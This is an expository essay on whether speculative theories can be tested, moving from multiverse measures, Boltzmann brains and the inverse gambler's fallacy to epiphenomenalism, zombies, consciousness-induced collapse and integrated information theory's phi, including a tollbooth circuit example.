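A natural way to count universes is in the order they form, but this requires choosing a clock, because relativity gives no unique order for distant events. One obvious choice leads to a false prediction. In a typical model, inflating space multiplies its volume by about 20 every 10⁻³⁷ seconds. If we count all the universes that form before some moment on this clock, those that formed one second later outnumber the earlier ones by a factor of about 10 to the power 10³⁷. Nearly all observers would then live in universes barely old enough to contain them. Our universe had existed for billions of years before the Earth formed, so physicists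 reject this measure.

Martel and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had "not thought through the problems associated with infinite subuniverses". They suggested counting astronomers per fixed number of baryons, the particles that make up atomic nuclei. Sorini and colleagues similarly use the fraction of matter that becomes stars.

*Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* notes that the observed value lies far below Weinberg's limit once early dwarf galaxies are included. It counts only what happens inside a region whose parts can exchange signals. This favours small values, because more vacuum energy brings the event horizon closer. With 100 times the vacuum energy, the final horizon is 10 times closer and the volume inside it is 1,000 times smaller. With this measure, the observed value is no longer surprisingly low.

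Barnes and colleagues say that whether the prediction succeeds "depends crucially on the measure". This makes the success less impressive, because physicists already knew the constant's value when they proposed most of the measures. A measure derived from a theory of gravity without using that value would provide a much better test.

### Boltzmann brains

Physicists can rule out some measures by checking what else those measures count. Gunn (2026), in *This is the best evidence yet that you don't actually exist*, describes Boltzmann brains, conscious brains that form from random fluctuations, complete with false memories. They are named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who considered whether the order around us might be a rare fluctuation.

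If vacuum energy stays constant, the universe will keep expanding and cool to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, but no further. At that temperature, the standard formula for thermal fluctuations gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10 to the power 10⁶⁹ that a one-kilogram brain will appear at a given place and time. An endless future contains infinitely many opportunities for such brains, called Boltzmann brains, to form. Stars shine for a limited time, so each kilogram of matter gives rise to only a finite number of ordinary observers. If we follow a region forever and count every observer in it, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers grows without limit.

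A Boltzmann brain is a brain formed by a random fluctuation. If it had our present experiences, it should expect them to break down at once, because its surroundings are almost certainly empty space. Our experiences have continued, which is evidence against a theory in which nearly all observers with such experiences are Boltzmann brains. Such a theory also undermines the evidence for it, because it implies that our memories are probably false, including those of the telescopes and experiments that led us to believe it.

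Gunn says that the only way to avoid the problem is for the universe to end. The physicist Don Page calculated in 2006 that, with one way of counting, our vacuum would have to decay within about 20 billion years, because otherwise expansion would create new space for brains faster than decay removed it. But dark energy may fade instead of staying constant, which would also avoid the problem. Sean Carroll and two colleagues proposed another solution in 2014, arguing that nothing fluctuates once empty space has settled into its final state, so the brains never form.

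Physicists can also choose a measure that counts only up to a moving cutoff. New bubbles keep forming, so at any cutoff most are too young to contain Boltzmann brains, though some old vacua still have to decay before the brains outnumber ordinary observers. The Boltzmann brain argument therefore refutes a combination of a measure, a long-lived vacuum and an assumption about fluctuations. Someone confident that our vacuum will last and that it fluctuates has to give up the measure.

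### Whether we should expect to be typical

The prediction also assumes that we are typical observers, an assumption Vilenkin calls the principle of mediocrity. In 2007 the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected that nobody selected us at random from all observers. They imagined a theory in which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Because Jupiter is much larger than the Earth, there would be far more Jovians than humans. If we assume that we are typical, we can reject this theory simply because we are human, without looking at Jupiter, which Hartle and Srednicki found absurd.

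Hartle and Srednicki proposed that our evidence is only that at least one observer sees what we see. This gives a good answer in the Jupiter case, but it makes large multiverses almost impossible to test. Barnes and colleagues compare a theory in which 99% of observers measure a vacuum energy as large as ours with one in which only 1% do, and say we should prefer the first, other things being equal. If both theories contain infinitely many observers, someone in each will certainly measure our value, so the likelihood ratio on Hartle and Srednicki's proposal is 1.

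In later work, Hartle and Srednicki treated typicality as an assumption to test together with the theory, which makes it an auxiliary hypothesis. A physicist who accepts the 0.5% figure from the star calculations could blame the multiverse, the measure or the assumption that we are typical, and the measurement alone cannot show which is wrong.

The physicist Daniel Harlow thinks this does not make the subject unscientific. In Inference's *Business as Usual* (2017), he imagines a multiverse theory with no adjustable numbers that correctly predicts all 19 parameters of the Standard Model and the six or seven of standard cosmology. We would have strong evidence for such a theory without ever seeing another region, just as we have evidence for quarks without seeing one. George Ellis replies there that physicists can repeat experiments on quarks as often as they like, but not on a particular distant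 region. Harlow's theory would answer much of this objection, because many precise successes are evidence wherever they come from. But he concedes that no such theory exists, and predicting a wide range of likely values for one number provides far less support.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The vacuum energy is one of several quantities that seem to have values suitable for life. Many people take this as evidence that there are many universes, since at least one of them would then probably be suitable. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that some versions of this reasoning commit what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six and wrongly concludes that the person has been rolling for a long time. That roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many came before it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gambler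 has learned nothing about the earlier rolls.

Hacking objected to the idea of a long series of universes, one after another. In 2000 Roger White extended the objection to universes that exist side by side. White argued that because other universes do nothing to make ours suitable for life, its suitability is no evidence that they exist.

John Leslie and other critics replied to Hacking that we could never have seen an unsuitable universe. Suppose the gambler waits outside, and someone calls him in as soon as a double six comes up. The chance that he enters is about 3% if there is one roll and 94% if there are 100. Being called in is therefore good evidence for 100 rolls over one, with a likelihood ratio of about 34.

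White answered that this kind of filter is not enough. If each possible roll had its own gambler waiting outside, who entered only if that roll was a double six, each gambler would also see only double sixes. But his chance of entering would be 1 in 36 whether or not the other rolls took place. We are like these gamblers if we could have existed only in this universe, and more like the man who waits for any double six if we could have found ourselves in any suitable universe.

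Physics does not settle which comparison is right. White's version requires us to identify our universe independently of its constants and ask how likely it was to be suitable for life. But it is hard to say what would make a bubble with different particles and a different history the same universe as ours. The rival version requires us to explain what it means to say that we might have lived in another universe, which is no clearer.

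Weinberg compares the vacuum energy to the Earth's distance from the Sun. It isn't surprising that we live on a planet where water is liquid, because there are many planets at many distances and life arises on the suitable ones. White's objection does not affect this explanation, since astronomers know from other evidence that the planets exist. We would need similar evidence of other universes to explain the vacuum energy this way with the same confidence. Martel and colleagues concede that astronomical observation alone cannot confirm that vacuum energy varies, and they expect advances in fundamental physics to decide the matter.

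### Looking for neighbouring vacua at a collider

One such advance could come from a collider. In *Landscapes at Colliders*, D'Agnolo, Ettengruber and Wang (2025) point out that Weinberg's argument does not specify the energy at which the many vacua arise. Part of the landscape could involve fields that the Large Hadron Collider can already excite. The vacua in that part would be close to ours in energy, though not necessarily in space.

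In their basic model, each new field can settle in one of two valleys. With N fields there are 2^N combinations, so 400 fields give about 10¹²⁰ vacua. Each field also has its own particle, which interacts with the Higgs boson, so collisions that make Higgs bosons could also make these particles. D'Agnolo and colleagues concentrate on particle masses between 0.1 and 200 GeV.

If the new particles interact strongly enough with one another, a heavy one decays into lighter ones, which decay in turn until the lightest become ordinary particles. In an example with 200 fields, a Higgs boson that decays this way typically produces about 12 particles. Most searches look for a few energetic particles, and the software that selects which collisions to record could easily discard one that produces a dozen low-energy particles. D'Agnolo and colleagues therefore recommend recording collisions with many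 low-energy particles. Existing searches could find the lightest of the new particles, but these would look like any other new particle, and finding them would not reveal how many vacua there are.

Their paper also contains a more ambitious model meant to explain why the Higgs boson is so light. In it, only universes with a light Higgs boson have enough vacua with different energies for one of them to match our small vacuum energy. The new particles in this model decay mainly into pairs of ordinary particles, which existing searches are better at finding.

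Discovering hundreds of related particles would be strong evidence for a complicated set of fields. If experimenters also measured how the particles interact, they could show that the fields have many possible resting states. They could not show that any other region of space has settled into one of those states, since that depends on what happened in the early universe. The particles might instead belong to one of the large families that theorists have proposed to explain dark matter and the masses of neutrinos. Finding no such particles would be little evidence against the landscape, which could lie at energies far beyond any collider.

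### How physicists divide

Two recent surveys asked physicists what explains the values of the constants and their apparent suitability for life. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) collected 85 questionnaires at a 2024 conference, and 79 respondents gave a single answer to this question. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) received 1,675 responses through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*.

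| Explanation | Copenhagen conference | *Physics Magazine* |
|---|---|---|
| Brute facts that need no further explanation | 33% | 26.0% |
| Anthropic selection in a multiverse | 24% | 19.9% |
| Necessity, or a physical principle | 9% | 15.7% |
| A Darwinian process, such as universes born in black holes | 10% | 6.2% |
| An intelligent designer | 3% | 8.9% |
| Other | 9% | 10.6% |
| No opinion | 13% | 12.6% |

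The multiverse came second both times, with less than a quarter of the answers. Neither group is a random sample of physicists. The first survey took place at a conference on black holes, and the second was open to anyone who found it online. In the second survey, 87 people chose both the multiverse and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. About 36 would have done so if the two answers were unrelated. The two kinds of multiverse have little physics in common, so the overlap may partly reflect a general willingness to accept things that nobody can observe.

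Neither survey had a separate question about the vacuum energy, where physicists may view anthropic reasoning more favourably. *Naturalness* describes it as both the most popular and the most controversial explanation of the cosmological constant among high-energy physicists.

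## Consciousness with no physical effects

We have direct access to our own experiences, unlike other universes, which are separated from us by distance or some other barrier. Experience here means how it feels to taste a lemon or have a toothache. Epiphenomenalists believe that events in the brain cause these feelings, but that the feelings have no effect on the brain or anything else physical. In their view, when someone with a toothache goes to the dentist, brain activity causes both the ache and the trip, and the ache plays no part in causing the trip.

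The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle in an 1874 essay, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. The engine sounds the whistle, but the whistle doesn't affect the machinery. The Spectator reported that Huxley extended the comparison from animals to people, whom he called "conscious automata". The comparison is imperfect, because anyone nearby can hear a whistle, but bystanders couldn't detect an experience that had no physical effects. William James, who rejected Huxley's view, seems to have introduced the name "epiphenomenalism" in 1890. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors at the time used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it.

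In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson defended the narrower view that qualia, the felt qualities of experiences, have no effect on the physical world, though they might affect other mental states. To show that qualia are not physical, he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about how people see colour. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time, she learns something new. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

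Listening to Mary would not settle whether Jackson was right. If qualia have no physical effects, physical causes alone determine what she says when she first sees a ripe tomato, and she would say the same thing without any experience of red. In his later *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson no longer held that Mary learns something new about how the world is.

### Zombies

David Chalmers explored epiphenomenalism in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. He argued that experience is a basic feature of the world, and that additional psychophysical laws connect it to physical processes by specifying which experience comes with which brain state. *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) compares these laws to Newton's law of gravity, which specifies the gravitational field that comes with a given mass.

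If such laws are additional to physics, there could have been a world with our physics but without them. Its inhabitants would be what philosophers call zombies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains, a zombie is exactly like a human being in every physical respect but has no experiences. It behaves as we do, and may spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Few if any philosophers think that zombies exist, but many think they are possible. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers argues from this possibility as follows:

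1. We can conceive of a world in which all the physical facts are the same as in ours but nobody has experiences.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then materialism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

In the strict sense used here, we can "conceive" of something if reasoning alone reveals no contradiction in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) that we can easily miss a contradiction. Someone who checks only 3, 5 and 7 might conclude that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 is not. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had shown zombies to be strange but had not found a contradiction. Both points are fair, so the support the argument gives its conclusion is limited by how confident we are that there is no hidden contradiction.

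Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it shows only that experience is not physical, and something non-physical could still have physical effects. Chalmers notes in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions* that many philosophers who clearly reject epiphenomenalism accept one or the other of the premises about zombies. Chappell pointed out to Yudkowsky that Chalmers himself does not commit to epiphenomenalism.

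### The argument from causal closure

To get from a non-physical experience to one without physical effects, epiphenomenalists rely on three premises:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is causal closure.
2. Experiences are not physical events.
3. A physical event with a sufficient physical cause does not also have a separate, non-physical cause.

Suppose that pain makes someone wince. By causal closure, nerve signals and other physical events are enough to cause the wince. If the pain is not one of these events, the wince has a second cause, which the last premise rules out. A nonphysical pain therefore does not cause the wince, and the same reasoning applies to every other physical event.

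Physicalists accept causal closure and hold that experiences are physical. They identify pain with some event in the brain, so pain causes whatever that brain event causes. But nobody can explain why this brain event should feel like anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that, without such an explanation, calling the two identical does not help us understand how the feeling affects behaviour.

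Interactionists think experiences are non-physical but have physical effects, so they reject causal closure. René Descartes believed the soul could move the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. If he was right, the gland would sometimes move without enough physical force to account for it, and sufficiently good instruments could detect this. The main evidence for causal closure is that scientists have not found events in the brain that lack a sufficient physical cause, although some philosophers think quantum measurement involves such events.

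A few philosophers think an action can have two sufficient causes, one in the brain and the other an experience. Julius Caesar's death may have had more than one sufficient cause, because several of his attackers probably stabbed him hard enough to kill him. But if every action had two sufficient causes, people would act the same way without their experiences, and nobody would need to mention experience to explain what they do. Other philosophers reply that an experience can cause an action in a weaker sense than producing it. Epiphenomenalists can agree, as long as the brain alone produces the action.

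*Epiphenomenalism, Naturally* (Robinson, 2003) quotes a description of the view as "a theory of last resort", which people adopt because they find the alternatives even less plausible. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Epiphenomenalism is falsifiable because it relies on causal closure. If neuroscientists found that certain neurons fire without sufficient physical cause whenever people feel pain, closure would be false and epiphenomenalism would lose its main support. Physicalism would fail the same test, so the absence of such neurons is evidence for both views over interactionism, but does not favour either over the other.

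Benjamin Libet's experiment on the timing of decisions did not settle whether consciousness has physical effects. He asked people to move whenever they felt an urge to, and to note the time of the urge on a clock. A characteristic brain signal began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, which suggests that the urge may come too late to start the movement. But a physicalist can say that one brain event started the movement and a later one was the urge. The experiment also depended on people's reports of their urges, so it could not show whether the experience of an urge contributes to reporting it.

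### The epiphenomenalist's own book

Two theories can have identical physical laws and starting conditions even if only one of them also has psychophysical laws that produce experiences. Such theories give the same probabilities for brain scans, diaries and screams, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for anything an outside observer could record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher G. F. Stout similarly said in 1931 that if epiphenomenalism were true, people without any experiences would still write books, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism.

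Yudkowsky applies this to books on consciousness. When a philosopher types that zombies are possible, brain activity sends signals down the nerves to the muscles that move the fingers. According to epiphenomenalism, these physical causes are enough without experience, so a zombie philosopher would type the same words for the same reasons. Chalmers accepted this about himself. He described his zombie twin, who writes chapter after chapter about consciousness, and concluded that "the explanation of my claims is also independent of the existence of consciousness".

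To show why he finds this unbelievable, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who leave behind a black box. People poke it, get no response and conclude that it has no effects. But they can see it and talk about it, so it must affect light and, through light, their brains. In his story, the aliens also left a second box that really has no effects, so nobody knows it is there. He thinks consciousness resembles the first box, because we notice it and talk about it.

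Yudkowsky calls the physical part of Chalmers, which types the book, the "outer Chalmers". In Chalmers's view, experience does not influence this part, so it has no good reason to write that experience exists. What it writes is still true, because psychophysical laws that never affected it happen to produce the experiences it describes. Yudkowsky considers this a miracle that rival theories do not need. Interactionists can say that experience makes people talk about experience, and physicalists can say that people are talking about a brain process that helps cause what they say.

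Chappell answered that a natural law is not a miracle. If a law guarantees that a certain brain state comes with pain, reports of pain are reliably true. This is correct, but the same physics is compatible with many other psychophysical laws. Under one, people would experience a sweet taste when they say they are in pain, and under another, only people born on a Tuesday would have experiences. Everyone would say the same things under all these laws, but under most of them our reports would be false. Chappell compares our luck in having a law that makes our reports true to our luck in having constants of physics that are suitable for life. But many physicists think the values of the constants need an explanation too.

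Chappell also denied that a zombie's book is mistaken. He holds that beliefs consist partly of experiences, so a zombie has no beliefs and its sentences mean nothing, like a book that monkeys type at random. Another commenter asked whether "the sun will rise tomorrow" would be meaningless when a zombie says it. This is a good objection, since a zombie's weather forecasts and train timetables would be as useful as ours.

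### Acquaintance and shared causes

Chalmers himself replies that an experience can justify a belief without causing it. He argues that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs". His zombie twin's brain goes through the same steps, but the twin has no experiences and so lacks this justification. Chalmers anticipates the objection that beliefs in a physical brain need a physical justification. He answers that the question is whether the person is justified, and that if dualism is true, a person is more than a brain.

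Yudkowsky responds that Chalmers's brain also wrote this reply, and that the zombie's book contains the same paragraph. Acquaintance may justify what Chalmers privately believes, but his book is not evidence that he has experiences, because the words would be the same without them. Readers who agree with the book have to rely on their own experiences.

In *Epiphenomenal Mind* (2019), a defence of epiphenomenalism, William Robinson argues that reports can convey knowledge of experiences that do not cause them. Suppose someone says "I am in terrible pain". On the interactionist's account, a brain event causes the pain, the pain causes a second brain event, and the second causes a third, which leads to the words. On Robinson's account, the first brain event directly causes both the pain and the second brain event. The pain does not directly cause the third event on either account, and nothing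 about that event shows whether the pain was a more distant cause. Robinson argues that if the third event conveys knowledge of the pain, it does so because it would not have happened unless the pain had just occurred, which is true on both accounts.

Similarly, a falling barometer does not cause a storm, but we can learn from it that a storm is coming, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Strøm-Hansen (2021) also defends Robinson's reply in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*.

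Robinson's reply works only if psychophysical laws connect brain events to pains, and in 2006 Michael Pauen asked how an epiphenomenalist could know that they do. We can check barometers against storms, but to discover a psychophysical law we would need to remember past feelings, even if we know what we are feeling now. If feelings have no physical effects, our brains would store the same memories without any past feelings.

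Alexander Staudacher replied that this resembles the doubt that we might be brains in vats, which physicists do not have to rule out before studying tables and chairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a parallel doubt about physicalism, that experiences might be identical to brain states combined with phases of the Moon, while memories depend on brain states alone. Staudacher is right that no theory can answer every doubt of this kind. However, we cannot dismiss Pauen's doubt just by preferring simpler theories, because it only removes laws from the epiphenomenalist's theory, while the doubts about vats and the Moon add a complication.

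### What having an experience can tell us

Epiphenomenalists can also reject the demand for outside evidence. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to explain missing energy, so proposing one without effects would have been pointless, but nobody proposed experience to explain something else. Chalmers says that experience "lies at the center of our epistemic universe" and treats it as one of the facts that a theory of the world has to explain.

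A person with toothache has evidence of the ache, even if the ache has no physical effects. This answers the objection that believing in such experience is like believing in a second world that never influences ours, since nobody has any evidence of that world. We can include the ache in Bayes' rule by counting it as an observation, separately from anything the person says or does.

| Theory | Prediction about words and brain scans | Probability of the ache, given the brain state |
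|---|---|---|
| Physics as we know it, and no experience | Those of ordinary physics | 0 |
| Epiphenomenalism | Those of ordinary physics | 1 |
| Physicalism that accepts experience | Those of ordinary physics | 1 |
| Interactionism | Different, if experience changes what the brain does | 1 |

A toothache refutes the theory that there is no experience, at least for the person who feels it, because the ache has zero probability under that theory. A philosopher who considers experience in this sense an illusion would dispute that probability. Even if we accept it, the ache is equally likely under epiphenomenalism, physicalism and interactionism, because we cannot tell from feeling it whether it is a process in the brain or whether it made us hold our jaw. Acquaintance with the ache therefore supports the existence of experience but not the claims that distinguish epiphenomenalism from the other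 two theories.

Jackson argued that experiences could seem to have effects without having any, so most people could be wrong to think that a toothache obviously makes them hold their jaw. In a Western, we see Lee Marvin's fist move across the screen and then John Wayne's head jerk in the same direction. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector and the film cause both. This reply leaves epiphenomenalists in an awkward position, since they trust acquaintance completely about whether experiences exist but not at all about what experiences do.

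### Why pleasant things are good for us

James thought that our feelings are evidence against epiphenomenalism. We generally enjoy what helps us survive, such as eating and keeping warm, and dislike burns and suffocation. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have died out. If feelings have no effects, animals that enjoyed being burned would have avoided fire just as carefully, so selection could not have removed them.

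Epiphenomenalists have a good answer to the simpler objection that useless experiences could not have evolved. Jackson argued that experience could be a by-product of useful brain activity, just as the weight of a polar bear's coat is a by-product of its warmth and does not help the bear. This explains why feelings exist, but not why pleasant feelings go with beneficial activities, which is the subject of James's argument.

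The argument avoids the problem of reports, because each of us can compare our own feelings with what is good for us. Two theories can therefore predict the same outward behaviour but give different probabilities that our feelings match what is good for us. Suppose there are ten kinds of beneficial or harmful activity, and the psychophysical laws were equally likely to make each one feel good or bad. If the ten were independent, the probability that all of them match would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

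Robinson answers that the ten are not independent. The brain has sensory systems, which detect things like heat and sugar, and a reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid whatever it has just done. Because both systems affect behaviour, selection can match them so that sugar activates the reward system and burns do not. Robinson holds that pleasure is the feeling that activity in the reward system causes. A single law connecting the reward system to pleasure then produces the whole match.

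This removes most of the coincidence. We can still ask why activity in the reward system feels good and not bad, but that is a single coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 1 in 2. Interactionists also need a law that could have gone the other way, because if pain made animals continue what they were doing and pleasure made them stop, selection would have made eating painful. Physicalists have to explain why the reward process is a good feeling, unless they can show that it could not have been anything else. So James's argument, though powerful against a long list of separate laws, is weak against Robinson's single law.

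### The departing galaxy

Yudkowsky can consistently reject epiphenomenalism and still believe in a galaxy that has crossed our cosmic event horizon. Well-tested laws imply that the galaxy still exists, and we would have to add a law to make it vanish. No tested law of physics implies that a brain state comes with a non-physical experience, so the epiphenomenalist has to add psychophysical laws that anyone who denies such experiences can leave out. If we prefer theories with fewer and shorter laws, we should believe in the galaxy and doubt the non-physical experience.

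However, a theory cannot leave out experience if experience is one of the facts it has to explain. The epiphenomenalist's most serious competitor is then the physicalist, who claims that no additional laws are needed because experiences are brain processes. Epiphenomenalists can object that physicalists still have to say which process is the taste of lemon and which is the smell of smoke. Unless someone can derive these identities from physics, physicalists may need as many identities as epiphenomenalists need laws, and simplicity would favour neither view.

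Other people's experiences are more like the galaxy. If we accept a law that a certain brain state comes with pain, it implies that anyone whose brain is in that state feels pain. A version that applied to only one person would need an added exception. Jackson uses a similar inference to explain how epiphenomenalists can know about other minds. If one newspaper reports a football result, we can expect another to report it too, although neither report causes the other. Similarly, we can infer a brain state from someone's behaviour, and the experience from the brain state. The inference is sound if the law is true, but the other person's behaviour is no evidence for the law.

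### A dualism with physical effects

Interactionism is more open to refutation than epiphenomenalism, because an experience that changes how matter behaves might leave a measurable trace. Chalmers and McQueen have developed one interactionist proposal, in which consciousness collapses quantum states. They explore the idea without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation.

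A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives, but a measurement always shows one of them. Textbook quantum mechanics does not specify which interactions count as measurements. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory. Before Wigner learns the result, quantum theory describes the friend as in a superposition of seeing each outcome. Wigner found this absurd and suggested that consciousness causes the superposition to collapse to a single outcome.

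Many physicists reject the idea that consciousness causes collapse because it implies dualism, while many philosophers reject dualism in which consciousness has physical effects because physics seems to be causally closed. Chalmers and McQueen point out that neither reason counts against combining the two views, because collapse may be a gap in physics that consciousness could fill. They add that a physicalist could also accept the proposal by identifying consciousness with a complicated physical property that triggers collapse.

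In the simplest version, a conscious state can never be in a superposition. The quantum Zeno effect rules out this version. A quantum system passes through superpositions on its way from one definite state to another, and over short times its chance of reaching the new state grows with the square of the time. If a single check at the end of some period has a 1% chance of finding a change, ten evenly spaced checks during that period each have only a 0.01% chance, or about 0.1% in total. With continuous checking, the system never changes. Forbidding superpositions of consciousness would have the same effect as continuous checking, so an unconscious person could never become conscious, for example by waking from a nap.

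Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow brief superpositions of consciousness, which collapse faster the more the experiences differ. They admit it is unclear what such a state would be like. To calculate the difference between two experiences, they use integrated information theory, which assigns physical systems an amount of consciousness and a mathematical structure that represents the experience. The structure matters because different experiences, such as seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one, might involve the same amount of consciousness. *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) notes that if collapse depended only on the amount, a superposition of two such experiences would never collapse.

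Integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness even to a pair of elements that swap their values, 0 or 1, at every step. An experimenter could put such a pair into a superposition on a quantum computer and look for interference between the alternatives. Interference would refute the combination of standard integrated information theory and the proposal that consciousness rapidly collapses superpositions. If careful experiments found no interference, and ordinary disturbances could not explain its absence, the proposal would gain support.

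Experimenters have built a quantum gate that puts two bits into a superposition of swapping and not swapping, but it lacks the feedback that the theory requires for consciousness. They have also found interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so anyone who thinks such molecules are conscious cannot hold that consciousness causes rapid collapse.

*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) describes how to build the pair from two photons in crossed optical cables whose ends feed back into their beginnings. Whether this device counts as conscious depends on an auxiliary hypothesis about what its basic units are. If the units are the photons, they form no integrated system, because the photons travel independently. The device has some consciousness only if the units are fixed places in the cables.

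They also proved that the collapse equation must be more complicated than it first appears. The pair has four possible states, and each differs from two of the others by 2 units and from the third by 4, like the corners of a square measured along its sides. The simplest equation gives each state one number and makes a superposition collapse faster the farther apart the numbers are. In effect, this places the corners of the square along a line, which cannot preserve all the distances. The numbers 2, 0, 4 and 6 give the correct gap for five of the six pairs of states, but the states numbered 0 and 6 are 6 apart instead of 2.

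Adding more terms to the equation solves this problem, but their number grows quickly. In the newest version of integrated information theory, one system of five elements has an experience with more than 13,000 relations, and the equation would need a corresponding number of terms. In that version, all four states of the swapping pair also count as the same experience, so a superposition of them would not have to collapse, and the proposed experiment would no longer test the idea.

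Supporters could also explain a failed test in other ways. Chalmers and McQueen mention that consciousness might require a minimum amount of integrated information, that collapse might be slow, or that a different theory of consciousness might be correct. A more direct experiment would isolate a person from the surroundings and look for interference between two experiences, much like David Deutsch's sealed-laboratory experiment. Interference would count against any theory in which human consciousness causes rapid collapse. Chalmers and McQueen call the experiment far-fetched and suggest that simulating a brain on a quantum computer may be more feasible, though a simulation might lack whatever causes collapse in a living brain.

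Most physicists do not expect such a test to succeed. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) calls the idea that consciousness causes collapse discredited, and repeats the physicist John Bell's question of whether the universe's quantum state could not collapse for billions of years, until a single-celled creature appeared. Chalmers and McQueen accept that the state might have remained uncollapsed for a very long time, and see no contradiction in that.

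Even a successful experiment would not show that experience is non-physical. Chalmers and McQueen describe "quantum zombies", whose brain states cause collapse directly, without any experience. These zombies would behave as we do, including saying that they are conscious. The experiment could show that certain brain states make quantum states collapse, but not whether they do so directly or through the experience that accompanies them. Chalmers and McQueen prefer the view that experience causes the collapse, partly because a basic law would then involve a basic property, and partly because they want experience to have some influence on what people do.

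## Theories of consciousness whose tests are disputed

If experience has no physical effects, as epiphenomenalists claim, instruments cannot detect it. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, instead identifies consciousness with a physical structure. Researchers could in principle work out this structure from how a system's parts affect one another. They have tested the theory for years, but critics argue that no experiment could test its central claim.

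### What phi measures

Tononi and his colleagues start from experience, not from the brain. They list six properties that they think every experience has, and ask what a physical system must be like to match them. One is unity. Someone looking at a blue book has a single experience, not one of blue and a separate one of a book. To match this, the system's parts must depend on each other so much that splitting the system would lose something, and phi measures how much would be lost.

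A simplified version of the calculation uses the pair of elements that swap their values, 0 or 1, at every step. If we know both values now, we can work out both values at the next step, which is 2 bits of information. But if we know only one element's value, we cannot predict its next value, because that will come from the other element. Splitting the pair therefore loses both bits. If each element kept its own value instead, we could predict each one separately, and splitting the pair would lose nothing.

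The full calculation considers past states as well as future ones and compares many ways of cutting the system, including cuts that block influence in only one direction. It uses the cut that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it severs. If influence runs only one way through a system, as in a row of dominoes, blocking the opposite direction changes nothing, so phi is zero and the theory implies that the system is not conscious.

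The current version of the theory has two such quantities. Small phi determines which systems are conscious, because a conscious system must have more of it than any system that overlaps it. Two people in conversation therefore remain two minds, as long as each brain has more small phi than the pair. Large phi is the amount of consciousness a system has. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports a large phi of 0.48 units for a network with few loops and 11,452 for a lattice full of loops.

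Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has calculated phi for a brain or any other real physical system. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, but in the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier states. The theory also requires searching through every way of dividing the brain into units and time into steps, and nobody has worked out how to do that.

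Experimenters therefore use substitutes for phi. In the most successful method, they send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response, which is varied and widespread in awake people but uniform and local in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors have used this method to assess brain-injured patients. Barrett and colleagues compare such substitutes to a country's economic output, which is a useful guide to its standard of living even though no formula connects the two. They add that the results arguably fit rival theories too, and so give little reason to prefer integrated information theory.

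### One tollbooth, two circuits

Two machines can behave identically but differ in phi. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both circuits store the count in three bits, but they use different codes.

| Quarters so far | Looped circuit | One-way circuit |
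|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth quarter returns both circuits to 000, which lifts the barrier.

In the one-way circuit, the first bit flips with every coin. The second bit flips only if the first was 1, and the third only if the first two were both 1. Each bit depends only on itself and the bits to its left.

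In the looped circuit, the first and third bits depend on each other. The code 010 changes to 101, while 011 changes to 001, so the first bit's next value depends on the third. Likewise, 010 changes to 101, while 110 changes to 010, so the third bit's next value depends on the first. Using the version of the theory current at the time, Hanson and Walker found that phi is above zero in every state of the looped circuit and zero in every state of the one-way circuit. According to the theory, the tollbooth with the looped circuit is slightly conscious and the one with the one-way circuit is not, although both work the same way for drivers.

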